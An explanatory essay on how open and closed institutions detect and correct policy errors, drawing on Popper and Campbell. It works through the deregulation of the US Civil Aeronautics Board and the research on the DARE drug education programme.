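# Open criticism and the correction of institutional errors: open societies and closed systems compared

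## How an institution finds and corrects its errors

Every government, company and public agency adopts some policies that turn out badly. Some notice within months and change course, while others carry on for decades. According to an old argument in political philosophy, much of the difference is due to openness. On this view, mistakes are found and fixed when people can question a decision in public and replace whoever made it, but pile up when the people in charge control what others may know and say. Supporters of the argument usually cite the Soviet Union, which censored its critics for nearly seventy years and broke up in 1991.

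Karl Popper (1902–1994), an Austrian-born philosopher of science, gave the argument its best-known form. He wrote his two main political works, *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) and *The Poverty of Historicism* (1944–45), while teaching in New Zealand, and called them his "war effort" against fascism. The terms used here come from his distinction between open and closed societies. An open system is a state or institution in which outsiders and subordinates can publish criticism and evidence without punishment, and in which decision-makers can be replaced. In a closed system, the people in charge control what anyone may know and say about their decisions. *The Open Society Revisited* (2025) stresses that real places fall somewhere between the two. It classes today's China and Russia as illiberal rather than closed in Popper's full sense, because they allow some civil liberties but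 lack proper checks on their rulers. A single country can also contain both kinds of institution, as when a hospital in a democracy operates in secrecy.

### Popper's case

Popper applied his view of science to politics. He held that scientific theories are guesses that never become certain, and that scientists make progress by trying to refute them and finding better ones when they succeed. He thought policies were guesses too. A minister who introduces a tax is predicting its effects, and societies are so complicated that the prediction will often be wrong. A sensible government therefore treats each policy as a trial and looks for ways it is failing. The people who live with those failures know the most about them, but they will speak up only if it is safe.

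A government may hear complaints and ignore them, so Popper thought people must be able to dismiss it. *On the Theory of Democracy* (Popper, 1987) distinguishes only two forms of state, those whose people can get rid of a government without bloodshed and those whose people can't. A government that voters can remove has a strong incentive to keep them content. Popper wanted philosophers to drop the old question of who should rule and ask how institutions can keep bad rulers from doing too much damage. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* points out, this theory doesn't need voters to be wise, only to judge results.

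Popper's most useful illustration, from his 1940 lecture *Ideal and Reality in Society*, is a benevolent dictator who wants to know whether his measures are helping people. Authoritarian rule discourages criticism, so complaints don't easily reach him, and without them he can hardly tell whether he is doing good or harm. The argument is strong because it applies even to a ruler who means well. But it assumes that he has no other way to find out, and closed states have spent a lot of money trying to develop other ways.

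### Small steps and grand plans

From the same premises, Popper concluded that reform should proceed by "piecemeal social engineering", meaning small, reversible changes whose results the reformer compares with what he expected. Reforming one institution at a time, such as health insurance, the courts or the schools, limits the damage if a reform goes wrong and makes it fairly easy to repair. It also gives the reformer some idea why a reform worked, since little else changed meanwhile. Popper also thought small reforms were easier to agree on. People quarrel endlessly about the ideal society, but Popper argued in *Utopia and Violence* that they can usually agree on which evils are most urgent, because they see poverty and disease around them every day.

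Popper criticized the opposite method, Utopian engineering, in which planners draw a blueprint for the whole of society and then rebuild everything to match. He argued that nobody knows enough to foresee what so many simultaneous changes will do. When surprises come, the planners have to improvise, and Popper called the result "unplanned planning". In his view, rebuilding a society also hurts many people for a long time, so the planners must learn to ignore complaints, and in silencing the unreasonable ones they silence the reasonable ones too. By then the sacrifices are so large, and so many powerful people have staked their position on the plan, that admitting failure becomes almost impossible.

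Popper's argument has weaknesses. He rarely named actual planners, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he at first regarded the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal. If Popper himself could misclassify Soviet policy, the distinction between piecemeal and utopian planning is hard to apply while events are still going on. The philosopher J. McKenzie Alexander also found a gap in Popper's logic. Popper wrote that planners "cannot possess" the knowledge they need, but his only reason was that they lack experience, which people can acquire. Alexander (2024), in *We can work it out*, thinks the conclusion still holds because Soviet planners spent decades acquiring that experience and still failed.

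### Campbell and the randomised trial

Popper told governments to compare expected results with actual ones but said little about how. The American psychologist Donald Campbell took up that problem in *Reforms as Experiments* (1969). He complained that most social programmes end without an interpretable evaluation, and he blamed the way politicians sell them. To get a reform adopted, its backers promise that it will work, so an honest test can then only embarrass them.

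His remedy was for politicians to commit to solving a problem and stay flexible about how. A governor would announce that the state will try Policy A for five years and switch to Policy B if nothing improves. If Policy A failed, the failure would not hurt the governor politically, because the job was to keep trying until something worked.

Campbell's best example shows how easily an honest official can misread a result. In 1955 Connecticut had a record 324 road deaths, and Governor Abraham Ribicoff ordered an exceptionally harsh crackdown on speeding. The next year there were 284 deaths, and Ribicoff credited the programme with saving forty lives. Campbell and the sociologist H. Laurence Ross re-examined the figures and found other possible explanations. The weather may have been drier in 1956, making the roads safer, and deaths had fluctuated for years before the crackdown. The most serious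 problem was that Ribicoff had acted because 1955 was so bad, and the year after an extreme year tends to be nearer the average whatever anyone does. After comparing Connecticut with four similar states and finding that its death rate kept falling faster than theirs through 1959, Campbell and Ross concluded that the crackdown did have some effect. They could make that comparison only because American states set their own traffic policies.

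A randomised trial gives the cleanest comparison. Chance decides who gets a policy, so later differences can be credited to the policy. Suppose 2,000 unemployed people apply for 1,000 places on a city's job-training course, and the city allocates the places by lottery. A year later, 560 of the 1,000 winners have jobs, as do 500 of the 1,000 losers. Because the lottery ignored age, skill and keenness, the two groups differed at the start only by chance, and chance alone would produce a gap that wide less than one time in a hundred. The best estimate is that the course put about 60 people into work. Without the losers for comparison, the city might have credited the course with all 560 jobs.

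The same figures can also be made to mislead. Suppose 700 of the winners finished the course and 300 dropped out, and that 455 of the finishers and 105 of the dropouts found work. An official who compares those two groups can report 65 per cent against 35 per cent, a gain of 30 points, when the real gain is six. The comparison is misleading because people who finish courses are more determined than those who drop out, and determined people are more likely to find jobs. Campbell ironically recommended this trick to what he called "trapped administrators", officials who can't risk an honest answer.

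Campbell argued that there is often too little help for everyone, and that a lottery is then the fairest way to share it, though the idea makes many people uneasy. He cited the trials of Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, in which researchers gave some children the vaccine and others a salt-water injection at a time when most children could not get the vaccine. A government that plans to cover everybody can still choose at random which districts go first and compare them with the districts still waiting.

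In a 1971 paper, Campbell extended these ideas to a whole society. The version eventually published, *Methods for the Experimenting Society* (Campbell, 1991), describes a country that tries out solutions boldly, evaluates them rigorously and drops the ones that fail. Citizens would have access to the records, so that anyone could recheck the official analysis and publish a disagreement. Campbell thought no such society yet existed. He also warned against using the idea as an excuse for delay, since some worthwhile reforms are too broad for any trial.

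### When small reforms add up to a bad system

American health care is the standard example cited against piecemeal reform. Congress created Medicare for people over 65 and Medicaid for some of the poor in 1965, required hospitals to treat emergencies regardless of payment in 1986, and added subsidised private insurance in 2010, all on top of the insurance that many Americans get through an employer. Each measure addressed a real problem. The economists Amy Finkelstein and Liran Einav argue in *We've Got You Covered* that the accumulated patches are the trouble and that the country should start again. A 2024 essay on the economics site Econlib accepts their history, though not their proposals, and compares the result to the work of an amateur who keeps repairing his own bad repairs. It argues that this outcome is to be expected partly because reformers get slow, muddled feedback from a health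 system that changes as they work, while car designers get quick, accurate feedback on problems that stay the same.

A defender of Popper can reply, with some justification, that Congress followed only part of his advice. It took small steps, but it seldom used a comparison group or promised to repeal what failed.

Alexander's objection would hold even if Congress had checked everything. The possible combinations of policies are like a mountain landscape, with better combinations higher up. A reformer who takes only small steps uphill will stop at the top of the nearest hill, even though there may be a much higher mountain across the valley. Reaching that mountain means changing several connected policies together and accepting that things may get worse for a while. Alexander's examples are Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal in the 1930s and the reforms of Clement Attlee's government in Britain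 after 1945, neither of which tried to rebuild all of society.

This seems right, and it weakens Popper's advice to keep reforms small. It does much less harm to his case for letting people criticise and dismiss their governments. Roosevelt and Attlee both faced a hostile press and regular elections. British voters removed Attlee in 1951, and the Conservatives who replaced him kept his National Health Service. Large reforms can therefore survive in an open system. When a reform makes things worse before they get better, it is even more important that people are free to ask whether the improvement is getting closer.

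### Four steps

The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari restated the argument in *Nexus* (2024), a book mainly about how artificial intelligence will shape the future (Robinson, *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*). He uses the term "self-correcting mechanism" for any arrangement through which an institution looks for its own errors and admits them. Examples include elections, independent courts, a free press and scientific journals, where researchers build careers by finding other people's mistakes. Harari argues that the strength of these mechanisms separates democracies from totalitarian states, where the centre presents itself as infallible and nobody has the standing to contradict it. He concedes that constantly exposing errors makes order harder to keep.

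An institution corrects an error in four steps: someone notices the error, the report reaches someone with power, that person acts, and someone checks the result. The term "self-correcting" is misleading because this process is not automatic.

Imagine a hospital that lengthens its night shifts to save money. A nurse notices that patients are getting the wrong medicine more often. She tells the ward manager, who tells the director. The director brings back the old shifts, and three months later someone counts the medication errors again and finds that they have fallen.

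Correction can fail at any step. The nurse may keep quiet because the last person who complained lost her job. The ward manager may report only "some teething problems". The director may have praised the new shifts in a newspaper and not want to look foolish. Or the hospital may bring back the old shifts without anyone counting the errors afterwards, and so never learn that the real cause was a new label on the medicine bottles. Counts can also mislead. When Orlando Wilson reformed the Chicago police, recorded petty thefts rose sharply because one of his reforms required officers to record them all.

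In an open hospital, the nurse can do more than tell the director. She can publish her figures as an evidence-based challenge, which is a public argument that uses data, a comparison or a trial, rather than authority, to dispute a policy. If the director still does nothing, the board can replace the director. In a closed hospital, correcting the error depends on whether the director wants to know about it.

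### Three rival claims

One serious rival to Popper's argument holds that closed states can learn well through their own channels. They can send inspectors, commission secret reports on the public mood, or try a policy in one province before extending it to the rest. None of the four steps requires publication, and a confidential memo may reach a minister faster than a newspaper campaign would. Campbell thought the experimenting society could grow out of communism as well as capitalism, and he named Yugoslavia, Poland and Czechoslovakia among the places where it might emerge. But he also thought the Leninist doctrine of a necessary dictatorship had in practice bred intolerance of criticism. Popper's defenders reply that frightened subordinates slant their reports, a difficulty political scientists call the dictator's dilemma. Both sides could be right about different countries or different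 kinds of error.

Other critics accept Popper's account of dictators but doubt his account of democracies. Freedom to publish a criticism doesn't oblige anyone to read it. Campbell was describing the United States when he wrote about trapped administrators and programmes without evaluations. Elections are also an imprecise way to correct policies, because a voter has one vote to cast on hundreds of them and may like one that doesn't work. Popper believed that a heavy defeat forces a party to learn from its mistakes, but a beaten party can just as easily draw the wrong lesson. On this view, openness gets errors noticed and reported but leaves to chance whether anyone acts on them and checks the results.

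The last claim is that a lack of information has never been what prevents correction. The people in charge often know that a policy is failing, and it continues because somebody powerful gains from it. A hospital might keep bad scheduling software, for example, because the director's brother-in-law sells it. Campbell worried that great inequalities of wealth, which give some people's preferences far more weight than others', might undermine decisions meant for the public good. Officials in a closed state also have posts and privileges to protect. The claim is partly compatible with Popper's view, since the power to dismiss a government is a remedy for this problem, but it contradicts the more comfortable idea that errors get fixed once the truth is known.

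Historians can often tell the two explanations apart by finding out what the people in charge knew, and when. If the files show that they had an accurate account for years and did nothing, ignorance can't explain the delay. If they acted soon after the first honest report reached them, ignorance probably explains why they hadn't acted earlier.

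## Airline regulation in the United States, 1938 to 1984

For four decades the Civil Aeronautics Board, a five-member federal agency, decided which American airlines could fly between which cities and what they could charge. Economists and lawyers argued for years that the Board made flying needlessly expensive, and in 1978 Congress voted to close it. Governments rarely abolish a regulator, especially one that its industry wants to keep. The main evidence against the Board was that fares differed greatly between routes of similar length, a comparison any newspaper reader could follow.

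### What the Board controlled

An airline that wanted to fly from one state to another needed the Board's permission for the route. According to *Airline Deregulation Is Working*, an early evaluation of the reform, the airline had to prove that passengers needed the extra service and that airlines already flying the route would not suffer substantial harm. The Board also had to approve fares, which it set by a formula based on distance, so competing airlines charged essentially the same price.

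Airlines could wait years for the Board's permission to fly a route. John Robson, who chaired the Board from 1975 to 1977, gives the example in *Airline Deregulation* of Continental Airlines, which waited eight years to fly between San Diego and Denver. The Board never heard some applications. In 1966 a charter company, World Airways, asked to carry passengers from coast to coast for $79. The Board gave the application low priority, then dismissed it as out of date under a rule for applications not heard within three years. Michael Levine, a lawyer who worked at the Board around that time, calculated with an airline economist that World would have earned 30 to 40 per cent on its investment. Levine noted in *Does Airline Regulation Benefit the Consumer?* (1976) that the industry had grown more than a hundredfold since 1938, but the Board had not licensed a single new long-haul domestic airline.

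The justification for regulation was that competition would be ruinous. Congress created the Board during the Depression, when firms of every kind were failing. The airlines themselves lobbied for regulation because they feared that rivals would cut fares until nobody made money and most went out of business. The economist Elizabeth Bailey, who later served on the Board, traces its route policy to a mistaken analogy with railways. Two railways between the same cities need two sets of track, which is wasteful, but Bailey points out in *Air Transportation Deregulation* that two airlines can share airports and airspace that the government already provides.

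Airlines couldn't compete on price, so they competed on service, with frequent flights and better meals. In the decade before the reform they filled only 50 to 55 per cent of their seats. Passengers' fares paid for the empty seats, and the airlines didn't make large profits because the extra flights used up the money.

### Fares inside California and Texas

The Board's authority covered only flights between states. State commissions regulated airlines that flew only within California or Texas, and gave them much more freedom. Pacific Southwest Airlines (PSA) operated this way in California, and Southwest Airlines began doing so in Texas in the early 1970s. They used much the same jets as the airlines the Board regulated and often flew the same routes.

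A Californian could therefore fly from Los Angeles to San Francisco for $22.50 in January 1976, while a traveller who bought the same journey outside the state paid $44. The table gives this and three other comparisons. The Florida fares come from *Competition in the Airlines* (Kennedy, Casey and colleagues, 1977), a debate among a senator, three airline presidents and Robson.

| Date | Fare inside one state | Fare under the Board | Source |
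|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | San Francisco–Los Angeles, 338 miles: $18.75 | Boston–Washington, 399 miles: $41.67 | Bailey |
| 1976 | Los Angeles–San Francisco: $22.50 | Same route: $44 | Levine |
| 1976 | Dallas–San Antonio: $25, or $15 on nights and weekends | Same route: $37 | Levine |
| 1977 | Miami–Orlando: $18 | Same route: $36 | Kennedy and colleagues |

Levine had described the California fares in the *Yale Law Journal* in 1965. William Jordan, an economist at UCLA, followed with a book in 1970. By comparing California with the north-east, he estimated that interstate fares in 1965 would have been 32 to 47 per cent lower without the Board. Reason's *Trends* (1973) reported this estimate and its main weakness, that Jordan had looked at only a few routes.

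Theodore Keeler, an economist at Berkeley, calculated what fares would have been without regulation on 30 busy routes across the country. He took the regulated airlines' own costs, adjusted them for efficiencies that PSA had achieved, and added a normal profit. He tested the model by using it to predict Californian fares. Kennedy later asked Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), to check the work. They got the same results from Keeler's data, replaced some of his statistics and extended the analysis to 110 routes. GAO's *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible In The United States* (1977) estimated that fares from 1969 to 1974 had been 22 to 52 per cent too high, costing passengers $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion a year. It warned that cheaper flights would also be more crowded and, on some routes, less frequent.

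This was not a planned experiment, so the comparison was weaker than a randomised trial. The airlines could argue that California was special, perhaps because it had better weather, busier routes or cheaper labour.

### The Kennedy hearings

In 1975 Edward Kennedy, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, held hearings on the Civil Aeronautics Board as chair of a subcommittee that oversaw how federal agencies worked. Stephen Breyer, a Harvard law professor on leave who later became a Supreme Court justice, organised them. According to Kennedy (1976), *The American Airlines Industry and the Necessity of Deregulation*, the inquiry included ten days of hearings, 72 witnesses and questionnaires to every airline.

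Breyer checked whether each defence of the high fares was true. Traffic couldn't explain the fare gap between Boston–Washington and San Francisco–Los Angeles, because the two routes carried similar numbers of passengers, about 981,000 and 915,000. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates safety, presented data showing that eastern weather added no extra cost. Kennedy said that PSA's pilots and mechanics belonged to the same national unions as their counterparts at the regulated airlines and earned the same wages. When the subcommittee asked the airlines' trade association to study the fare gap, the association could account for only about $6 of a difference that was $20 to $30 on most routes.

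Much of the difference in fares came from how the airlines used their planes. American Airlines put 121 seats in a Boeing 727 and filled 55 per cent of them, while PSA put 158 seats in the same plane and filled 60 per cent. PSA therefore spread the cost of a flight over about 95 passengers and American over about 67. That alone isn't enough to double a fare, but the GAO's auditors also found other savings, such as flying each plane for more hours a year.

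The airlines' better argument was that profits on busy routes paid for loss-making flights to small towns that would otherwise have no service, and that competition would eliminate those profits. Kennedy's staff asked which routes were subsidising which others and, he said, got no credible answer. They then examined several airlines' books and found no significant cross-subsidy. The Board was also doing little to protect small towns. A third of the communities on its network had lost their regulated service in fifteen years, and small commuter airlines outside the Board's control had taken over service to about two-thirds of those. Edwin Colodny, president of Allegheny Airlines, fairly replied that half of the cities that lost service between 1962 and 1976 had produced fewer than five passengers a day.

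James Landry, the trade association's lawyer, predicted in *Some Plain Talk About Airlines and Regulations* (1976) that after deregulation about 25 airports would have plentiful flights and the other 425 only sporadic ones. He also predicted higher fares and warned that hospitals might have trouble getting short-lived drugs. Southwest's president, Lamar Muse, had contrary evidence. His airline had started flying to the Rio Grande Valley, not an obviously rich market, and traffic there had risen from 123,000 passengers in 1974 to 500,000 in 1976. Breyer recalled Muse testifying that people who used to drive across Texas with chicken coops on the roofs of their cars now brought the coops on the plane (PBS's *Deregulation*).

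### Kahn and the end of the Board

Some of the Board's staff came to agree with its critics. Reason's *Freedom in the Skies 1979–1989* recounts that Robson's predecessor as chairman asked a task force to consider, without preconceptions, whether regulation served consumers at all, and put Roy Pulsifer, a well-read internal critic, in charge of it. A staff review then recommended deregulation, and by 1977 the Board had officially concluded that the existing system no longer served the public.

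Alfred Kahn, who had written the leading treatise on the economics of regulation, became chairman that summer. Previously, a newcomer had to prove that its service was needed. Without waiting for a new law, Kahn's Board reversed the burden of proof by ordering airlines to "show cause" why it should not allow deep discounts or let any carrier fly to neglected airports such as Newark and Chicago's Midway. He let airlines cut fares before letting them raise fares, so that passengers and Congress would see the benefits first.

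Congress deregulated air cargo in November 1977, a year before passenger service. The cargo airlines wanted it, and the passenger airlines, busy with the fight over their own deregulation, didn't object. The Board had confined Federal Express to planes so small that the company flew several of them side by side on busy routes. Federal Express now bought jets seven times the size, and its shipments grew by 38 per cent in 1978, compared with 15 per cent the year before. The chaos that opponents had predicted did not occur. Popper recommended trying reforms on a small scale in this way, although Congress had split the bill because the passenger half was stuck, not to run a trial.

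President Carter signed the Airline Deregulation Act in October 1978. It phased out control of routes by the end of 1981 and control of fares over the following two years. The Board closed at the end of 1984.

### Whether the evidence did it

In 1976 Levine told an audience at Caltech that deregulation was unlikely because too many organised groups gained from the system and each passenger lost too little to fight it. Most economists who studied regulation agreed with him. George Stigler had argued in 1971 that regulated firms tend to capture their regulators. The Board's record of keeping newcomers out fits that theory well, but the theory doesn't explain why Congress abolished the Board.

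The standard study, *The Politics of Deregulation* (1985) by the political scientists Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk, covers airlines, trucking and telecommunications. They asked how a public interest spread thinly over millions of people prevailed over powerful companies and unions, and gave much of the credit to ideas. Economists almost unanimously favored deregulation, and officials and politicians came to share their view.

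The timing makes it hard to credit criticism alone for the reform. The economist Lucile Keyes had criticised airline regulation in print in 1949, as the Hoover Institution notes, and Levine's article was ten years old when the hearings opened. The new factor in the 1970s was inflation, which made any promise of lower prices attractive. Derthick and Quirk accept this, and argue that politicians who suddenly need a response have no time to invent one, so they take the best-developed idea available.

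Political ambition also mattered. Breyer warned Kennedy that the subject was dull but said that lower fares would make him look like a champion of the consumer, according to Portside's *The Surprising Collection of Politicos Who Brought Us Destructive Airline Deregulation*. President Ford's administration was working on its own proposal, and its acting transport secretary was the first executive-branch witness to testify for deregulation (FindLaw). *The Curious Origins of Airline Deregulation*, a historical article, also traces deregulation partly to the New Left's distrust of bureaucracy.

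The airlines were not fully united either. The cargo companies and Southwest wanted more freedom, and Kennedy said that some of the regulated airlines backed his bill. Colodny was nearly as worried about American Airlines as about Congress, and wanted to bar the four strongest airlines from new routes for at least five years. Still, most of the big airlines and their unions fought the bill.

Inflation and ambition explain why Congress acted in the 1970s, but not why it chose less regulation. The government had recently fought inflation with wage and price controls, and an angry public might have wanted a tougher Board that refused fare increases. The Californian and Texan fares were a strong reason to loosen regulation instead. Levine judged in *Revisionism Revised?* (1981) that these fares were probably indispensable in winning over sceptics, among them Howard Cannon, the powerful chairman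 of the Senate's aviation subcommittee. Levine and Bailey both worked with Kahn, so they had reasons to like an account in which good arguments win. But the account is plausible because Cannon had little to gain from the change. As late as 1976, Levine had counted the chairmen of the key committees among its firm opponents.

Ignorance is a poor explanation for the Board's own delay, because PSA had competed for years, at published prices, with the airlines the Board regulated. Of the four steps of correction, action was the one that failed for so long. Publishing the evidence helped mainly by moving the decision from the Board to people who had less invested in the old system.

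### Fares, service and competition since 1978

Passengers paid 10.08 cents a mile in 1970 and 4.20 cents in 2006, in 1978 dollars. Deregulation accounts for only part of that drop, since jets were already making flying cheaper. A better test compares actual fares with those that the Board's formula would have produced. Using that test, the economists Severin Borenstein and Nancy Rose, whose work Bailey cites, estimated that fares in 2005 were about 30 per cent below the regulated level, a gain to consumers of roughly $28 billion that year. ITIF, a Washington think tank that defends the industry's record, reports in its *Comments to the Departments of Justice and Transportation* (2025) that inflation-adjusted fares have kept falling since. No one can run the same test for air cargo, because the Board dropped many of its reporting requirements when Congress deregulated that industry.

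The Federal Aviation Administration continued to regulate safety, which was never the Board's main job, throughout deregulation. Fatal accidents continued to become rarer after 1978.

The record on small towns is more mixed. Landry's 25 well-served airports never came about, partly because airlines reorganised their routes around hubs, where passengers change planes. A small city with one flight to a hub can reach most of the country. Congress also replaced the supposed cross-subsidy with open payments for service to small communities. But New America's *Hard Landing* blames deregulation for cutting off large parts of the country, worsening service and lowering wages, and urges Congress to reconsider.

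The reformers' predictions were least accurate on competition. Levine had predicted many more airlines and simpler fares. New airlines did appear, but after mergers and bankruptcies four carriers now hold about 80 per cent of the domestic market (Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Hearing Looks at Antitrust Issues in Airline Sector*), so Colodny's warning about concentration was a good forecast. Fares became far more complicated. Many economists had also expected the threat of new rivals to keep prices down, since an airline can move a plane to another route overnight. That did not happen in the 1980s and 1990s, when an airline that dominated a hub typically charged about 20 per cent more there. ITIF replies that the number of competitors on individual routes has gone up and that discount carriers now have nearly half of domestic passengers. Routes can gain competitors even as the national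 market becomes more concentrated, and the number of airlines on the route matters more to someone buying a ticket.

According to the John Locke Foundation, Breyer, by then a justice, was pleased about fares but said that nobody had foreseen the crowded airports or how unfairly deregulation might treat airline workers. He was wrong about the workers. At the 1977 debate a representative of the machinists' union asked Kennedy for job protection in the bill, and Colodny said employees feared that cheaper newcomers would undercut their wages. Several airlines later used bankruptcy to break their labour contracts or hand their pension costs to the government.

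## Drug education in American schools

Ineffective drug education is harder to detect than an overpriced air fare, because nobody can watch a school lesson and tell whether the pupils will use fewer drugs at eighteen. Researchers had to survey thousands of children for years to find out whether Drug Abuse Resistance Education (DARE), the most widely used drug-prevention programme in American schools, reduced drug use. By 1994 they had good evidence that it made little difference, but more and more schools adopted it for several years afterwards.

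### Police officers as teachers

The Los Angeles police and the city's school district started DARE in 1983. Uniformed officers taught one lesson a week for 17 weeks, mostly to children aged ten to twelve. According to *Past and Future Directions of the D.A.R.E. Program* (Ringwalt, Greene and colleagues, 1994), a review for the Justice Department, officers trained for at least 80 hours before teaching. They taught pupils what drugs do, how to resist pressure from friends and the media, and how to be more assertive.

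Nancy Reagan was telling children to "Just Say No" at the time, and other places soon asked Los Angeles to help them start their own programmes. Congress passed a law in 1986 to pay for drug education, and DARE was the only prevention programme it named, as Ennett, Tobler and colleagues (1994) point out in *A Meta-Analysis of Project DARE Outcome Evaluations*. About 3 per cent of the money for state and local programmes had to go to DARE or courses like it. Hardly anyone had evaluated the lessons by then. In 1994, 52 per cent of school districts used DARE in at least one school. By the early 2000s the figure was 75 to 80 per cent, by DARE's own counts.

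### What the evaluations found

Ennett and her colleagues did a meta-analysis, combining the results of the eight most rigorous evaluations of DARE they could find. The average effect on drug use, measured soon after the course, was 0.06 standard deviations, and the eight results ranged from 0.00 to 0.11. This means that the average DARE pupil did better than about 52 per cent of the comparison pupils, when a course with no effect would give 50. Courses that had pupils discuss and practise, instead of mostly listening, did substantially better.

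The Justice Department paid for the meta-analysis as part of its review, but its research arm refused to publish it, according to Reason's *Drug Prevention Placebo*. The *American Journal of Public Health* published it anyway. In a closed system, the refusal would probably have kept the findings from the public.

DARE's defenders could fairly say that few eleven-year-olds use drugs, so no course could reduce their drug use by much that soon. Its effect had to be measured when the children were older. In Lexington, Kentucky, researchers randomly assigned 23 schools to DARE and eight to the drug lessons in the ordinary health curriculum, then followed the pupils. A year after the course, the DARE group had stronger views against drugs, but the difference had disappeared by tenth grade. Lynam, Milich and colleagues (1999), in *Project DARE*, traced 1,002 of the original 2,071 pupils at about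 age 20. The DARE group did no better than the other group on drug use, attitudes to drugs or self-esteem.

Senator Richard Durbin then asked the GAO, Congress's auditor, for a review. *Youth Illicit Drug Use Prevention* (2003) started from 27 articles and kept the six that met at least three of four standards, such as a comparison group and a follow-up of two years or more. None of the six found a statistically significant difference in illicit drug use. But they covered only three groups of pupils, so they provided less independent evidence than six separate studies would.

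| Evidence | Design | Follow-up | Drug use among DARE pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ennett and colleagues | Eight evaluations combined | Soon after the course | Lower by 0.06 standard deviations |
| Lexington, Kentucky | 31 schools, random assignment | 2, 5 and 10 years | No significant difference |
| Colorado Springs | 38 schools, no random assignment | 3 and 6 years | No significant difference |
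| Illinois | 36 schools, random assignment | Up to 6 years | No significant difference overall |

The Illinois researchers also found drug use 3 to 5 percentage points higher among suburban pupils who had taken DARE. Newspapers covered this widely, but a result from one subgroup in one study is weak evidence of harm. The Lexington study compared DARE with other drug lessons, so it shows only that sending a police officer for 17 weeks was no better than what schools already did, not that DARE was worse than nothing.

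### Why schools kept it

DARE was popular. In a survey by Ringwalt and colleagues, the officials who ran drug education in school districts rated it far above other programmes. One DARE director told Governing that the negative findings were "like kicking Santa Claus to me". Few parents would object to teaching children to refuse drugs. Most children did not go on to have a drug problem, whether or not they took the course, but parents at a DARE graduation saw only children who had taken it, so the course appeared to work.

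The organisation that ran the programme, DARE America, fought the studies. Its founder called the Lynam paper "voodoo science", according to the Washington Post's *Study Fails to Find Value in DARE Program* (1999). DARE America usually replied that researchers had tested an old version of the course, which it had since revised. Richard Clayton, who ran the Kentucky research, answered that the revision was slight. Dennis Rosenbaum, who led the Illinois study, later wrote that "reputations and careers were ruined" and that DARE America had used lawyers to sue or threaten its critics, which would mean the debate was less open than it looked.

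*The Complicated Relationship between Research and Practice* (Berman and Fox, 2009) describes visits by Carol Weiss's team to 16 school districts in four states. Half of the districts still used DARE. Nearly all the officials knew about the negative findings, and some had kept the newspaper cuttings. Weiss, a Harvard professor who studied how governments use research, had assumed that schools had not heard about the evidence. Several officials had considered the findings and kept the programme anyway. A school board member in Massachusetts said it was "silly" to expect one course to lower drug use. Others valued the friendly contact between police and children, or believed that their own DARE programme was better than most.

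The argument about police contact is the best of these. A town may reasonably want children to know a police officer, and few evaluators had measured whether the children came to trust one. But the Illinois study measured attitudes to the police and found that the improvement wore off within a year or two. Rosenbaum also objected that DARE America had sold the course purely as drug prevention, which was what Congress was paying for. The claim to run an unusually good DARE program is weaker, because DARE America controlled lessons and training centrally to keep them much the same everywhere.

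### Federal money and a new curriculum

Some places dropped DARE because of the research. Seattle's police chief gave it up in 1996, and in 2000 the mayor of Salt Lake City took it out of the schools, calling it "a fraud on the people of America" (Reason's *DARE Aware* (2001)). Six of the districts in Weiss's study had also stopped, each partly because of the evidence. In one, the health coordinator read a critical magazine article that her husband had saved for her. In another, a persistent local critic took the studies to the town's governing board and won, over the superintendent's objections.

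Federal money put pressure on all districts at once. From July 1998, the Education Department expected districts that wanted federal drug-prevention grants to choose programmes supported by evidence, according to a report by Rosenbaum reproduced by DrugSense. A federal list of effective and promising programmes left out DARE that year, and Congress wrote the list into law in 2002. Districts could still legally use DARE, but many officials took the list as a ban. A House subcommittee also told DARE America to revise its lessons.

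In May 1998 federal officials brought DARE's managers and their critics together for a tense meeting. Youth Today's *A DAREing Rescue* (2001) credits these talks with DARE's decision to overhaul its course and accept a large independent evaluation, for which the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation gave $13.7 million. The foundation preferred repairing DARE to replacing it, because no other programme had such a network of schools and trained officers. In 2001 DARE's president, Glenn Levant, told the *New York Times* that he was not claiming the old course had been effective.

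The new evaluation covered six cities, but Hurricane Katrina scattered the New Orleans pupils, and the comparison schools turned out to be teaching drug lessons of their own. Before the final results came out, DARE America had agreed to use a different curriculum for middle schools, keepin' it REAL, whose capitals stand for refuse, explain, avoid and leave. In 2012, 18 years after the meta-analysis, DARE's scientific advisers recommended that curriculum, and the staff helped adapt it for the younger children who had always been the program's main audience.

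The evidence for the replacement curriculum is thin. D.A.R.E. cites three large studies, but in those studies ordinary teachers taught the lessons, and the pupils were older. Scientific American's *The New D.A.R.E. Program* reports that the curriculum's developers also wrote several of the studies that persuaded D.A.R.E. to adopt it. CrimeSolutions, the Justice Department's rating service, rates the original D.A.R.E. as ineffective and all three studies it reviewed of the new middle-school course as inconclusive.

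Under a contract with DARE America, Hansen, Beamon and colleagues (2023), in *D.A.R.E./keepin' it REAL elementary curriculum*, tested the version that officers teach to fifth graders. One year on, 1.8 per cent of the pupils had drunk alcohol in the past month, against an estimated 9.7 per cent had they not taken the course. The researchers had no actual comparison group, so they calculated the second figure with a formula based on each child's age and attitudes and on data from earlier studies. The pandemic had also closed schools, and only 24 per cent of the original 6,122 pupils supplied usable answers at the one-year follow-up. The researchers acknowledge the extreme losses and the difficulty of measuring an effect on children who hardly drink.

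Researchers have run better tests in Brazil, where police teach a translation of the same curriculum. *Effectiveness of a school-based substance use prevention program taught by police officers* (Sanchez, Valente and colleagues, 2021) reports two trials that randomly assigned whole schools and covered about 4,000 fifth and seventh graders in São Paulo. Pupils who took the course did no better on drug use than those who didn't, and the seventh graders seemed more inclined to smoke in future, according to *Implementation fidelity of a Brazilian drug use prevention program*. American children may respond differently, but trials with real comparison groups deserve more weight than studies with calculated ones. So DARE replaced a course that researchers had shown to be ineffective with one that nobody has yet shown to work when police officers teach it.

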